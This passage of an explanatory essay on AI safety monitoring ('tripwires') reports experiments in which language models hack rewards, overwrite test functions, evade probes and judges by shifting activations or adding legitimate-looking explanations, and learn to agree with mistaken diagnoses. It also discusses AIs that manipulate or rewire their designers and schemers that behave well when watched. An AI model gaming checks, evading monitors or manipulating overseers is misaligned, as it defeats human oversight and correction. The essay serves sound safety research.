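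Yan and Hewitt also made the model's reasoning more revealing. They gave another language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and had it describe what the reward favoured. For the coding task, it wrote in one description that the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. The researchers then restarted the training with this description in half of the prompts, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning when the description was absent. The monitor now caught 85% of the hacks, and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

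The models still hacked 79% of the time, compared with 87% before, so the method exposes the conflict without removing it. It also caused more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the rating task. But the descriptions may still be useful, because a designer who reads that the reward favours buggy programs can correct the reward before training again.

### Training against the check

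If designers penalize a system during training whenever the tripwire fires, the system can avoid the penalty either by giving up the unwanted behaviour or by keeping it and changing whatever the check reads.

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues reported experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the function that tested its work. The researchers penalized it whenever a probe or a language-model judge detected cheating, and repeated each experiment ten times. Most runs still ended in cheating. With the probe, the model first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Later, its activations shifted so that the same text looked less suspicious to the probe. With the judge, more of the cheats came with explanations that made them look legitimate. The share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

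The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. The artificial monitors' errors had no pattern, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them.

The rewards explain why this matters. A program earned 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and a flagged program lost 3. The model could honestly solve about 35% of the problems. If every program runs and the monitor is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

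cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

An honest attempt earns more. But if the model finds a style of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating earns 2.0. If the monitor's errors are random, no style of cheating is harder to catch than another, but cheating can still earn more when errors are frequent. With 30% of verdicts wrong, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65.

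Nobody can build the artificial monitor in practice, because it requires the correct verdicts. The lesson for real monitors is to combine checks whose errors have little in common. Judges from different developers may still share too many errors, since three that took no part in the training also became much less accurate. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had performed about equally well before training. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will remain.

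Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult, because small penalties didn't stop the cheating and large ones encouraged evasion. With the heaviest penalties, which grew with the monitor's suspicion, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

### Refitting a probe

A probe can stop working even when the information it was trained to detect is still present in the model. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle and instructed it not to open a file that contained the answer. They used a score read from the model's internal activations to discourage it from opening the file.

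In one version, the training algorithm traced the score back through the model's activations and adjusted them directly to lower it. This stopped the peeking, but the original probe's accuracy at recognizing forbidden actions fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. In the other versions, the score only reduced the reward, and the original probe kept an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90. A new probe, fitted to the changed activations, reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage tested. The model still represented the difference between forbidden and permitted actions, but no longer in the form the original probe was fitted to detect.

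Wong and colleagues found a substantial shift even though their penalty also affected only the reward. One likely reason is that their model usually kept cheating, so evading the probe continued to increase its reward. In the number puzzle, the model stopped peeking within about ten updates, so there was little cheating left for the probe to detect. The two teams also measured the shift on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

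In a second experiment, on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues found that a probe can fail badly with no obvious sign. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A refitted probe still reached at least 0.83.

Refitting a probe requires new labelled examples. These are easy to get for whether a model opened a file, but for an acceptance estimate the labels must reflect what the system *believes* its designers would accept. If training has changed that belief, a probe fitted to people's own judgments might detect signs of a bad plan in the activations and so hide the fact that the system no longer thinks the plan is bad. Engineers should therefore compare the old and new probes regularly and investigate any differences before relying on the new one.

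### Keeping the tripwire out of training

The reason for keeping a tripwire out of training is the same as for keeping exam questions secret. A pass is good evidence that there is no conflict if the system was never rewarded for passing, but a system trained against the check may only have learned to get past it.

Keeping the tripwire out of training gives up a training signal that can work very well. In the number puzzle, ordinary training raised the peeking rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalizing the internal score nearly eliminated peeking, and the model came to solve 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles it had not trained on, where peeking fell from 30% to at most 0.4%. A tripwire used only for detection would not reduce peeking, so designers could have to stop the system on nearly every task.

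One compromise is to discard flagged attempts, so that the system learns nothing from them. When Wong and colleagues did this with a probe, the model's activations no longer shifted in ways that evaded it, but the model still learned cheats that the probe missed. The method brought no benefit when judges did the flagging instead. In the number puzzle, discarding the attempts that involved peeking prevented the habit in only one of three runs.

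It seems better to respond to an alarm by fixing the reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched their coding model to a complete test suite, the model mostly stopped hacking but could still recognize a hack. Designers who can't write a better reward could instead train against one check and reserve another of a different kind, such as running the finished program on fresh inputs.

Even a reserved check can lose its value if designers use it to choose between trained systems. Suppose 5% of systems with a wrong objective pass the check by chance. If designers train 20 such systems independently and keep any that pass, there is a 64% chance that they will keep at least one. They should record how often they use the check, and find out why a system failed before training another.

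### Changing the designers

A conflict can also go undetected if the AI changes the designers themselves, which the earlier routes do not do. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) describes an AI that satisfies its programmers by rewiring their brains. A check that then asked the programmers whether they were satisfied would find no conflict.

Loosemore answered that such an AI would have to ask before it rewired anyone. He also accused Yudkowsky of a double standard, because Yudkowsky's AI seemed free to override its checking code for efficiency but not to override its motivation code when the programmers told it there had been a mistake.

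Yudkowsky and Loosemore were assuming different designs. Yudkowsky treats approval as a quantity to maximize, and approval from programmers whose brains the AI has altered still counts. An AI with that design does exactly what its code specifies when it rewires them. It overrides nothing, so the charge of a double standard fails. Loosemore treats approval as a permission that the AI must first get from programmers it hasn't yet altered. His answer works for that design, provided that the request describes the whole plan, the programmers understand it, and trying to persuade them counts as an action in its own right.

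Commenters on Loosemore's essay challenged these assumptions. One imagined an AI that asks to build tiny machines to make people happier, gets permission, and uses them to take control of the programmers. Loosemore dismissed the objection, saying his paper had already answered it. Even if using the machines on the programmers needs separate permission, as he could fairly have replied, it may be too late to refuse once the machines exist. A rule about asking before each action also doesn't by itself make the AI disclose what the action is for.

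Another commenter suggested that a clever enough AI wouldn't need force, because it could influence people's choices until they wanted the dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that the AI would first have to ask people's permission to influence them, and that they would refuse. The commenter doubted that people could understand such a request from a system far more capable than they are. The commenter later added that the AI could lead people to the drip through pleasures that they accept one at a time.

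The acceptance estimate covers the complete plan, so it handles these cases better than a literal request for permission. But the estimate depends on the system's prediction of the designers' answer, so the plan can still pass if the system has a wrong or corrupted belief.

The system also has to estimate what its designers intended on a fixed date. If it updates the estimate after every step, the designers might accept each of ten small changes as it happens, even though they would have rejected the combined result at the start. A dated record of their intent would prevent this, but it would also cause false alarms when they have genuinely changed their minds. People who have had no contact with the system should approve any changes to that record.

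In a much milder version, a coding agent could ask a tired engineer whether it may "simplify the comparison" in a test, and the engineer could agree without looking. If the agent stores this as evidence of what its designers want, its next estimate of how well a rigged test matches their intent will be higher.

### Which misses need a scheming system

A scheming system understands the check and deliberately passes it to keep pursuing an objective that it knows its designers would reject. Scheming isn't needed to explain any of the training experiments described here. The model that learned to evade probes and judges in Wong and colleagues' tests had only four billion parameters and wrote no reasoning before its answers. Yan and Hewitt's experiments had no monitor to evade during training. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" for what happened to their probes because it suggests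 an intent to conceal. Training reinforces whatever changes improve the score, and some of those changes make a probe unreliable.

A system would have to be scheming to lie to the tripwire because the truth would stop it, or to ask for a harmless-sounding permission as part of a hidden plan. Yudkowsky's AI could rewire its programmers openly, without scheming, but it would probably have to scheme to get that plan past a check. The evidence for scheming is much weaker. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. A schemer might do the same, but the model may simply have taken the task more seriously.

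An AI system can also influence people's opinions without planning to. In a medical experiment, Wong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, although a correct answer earned twice the reward. A system like this could reinforce its designers' mistakes.

When a system evades detection because of ordinary training, the evasion will probably recur on similar tasks, so engineers can sample the system's work, label the failures and refit the probe. But a scheming system might behave well whenever it suspects that someone is collecting samples, so engineers would refit the probe only on its good behaviour. To catch it, designers would need evidence that it can't easily control, such as logs kept on another computer and tests of its finished work on inputs it has never seen.
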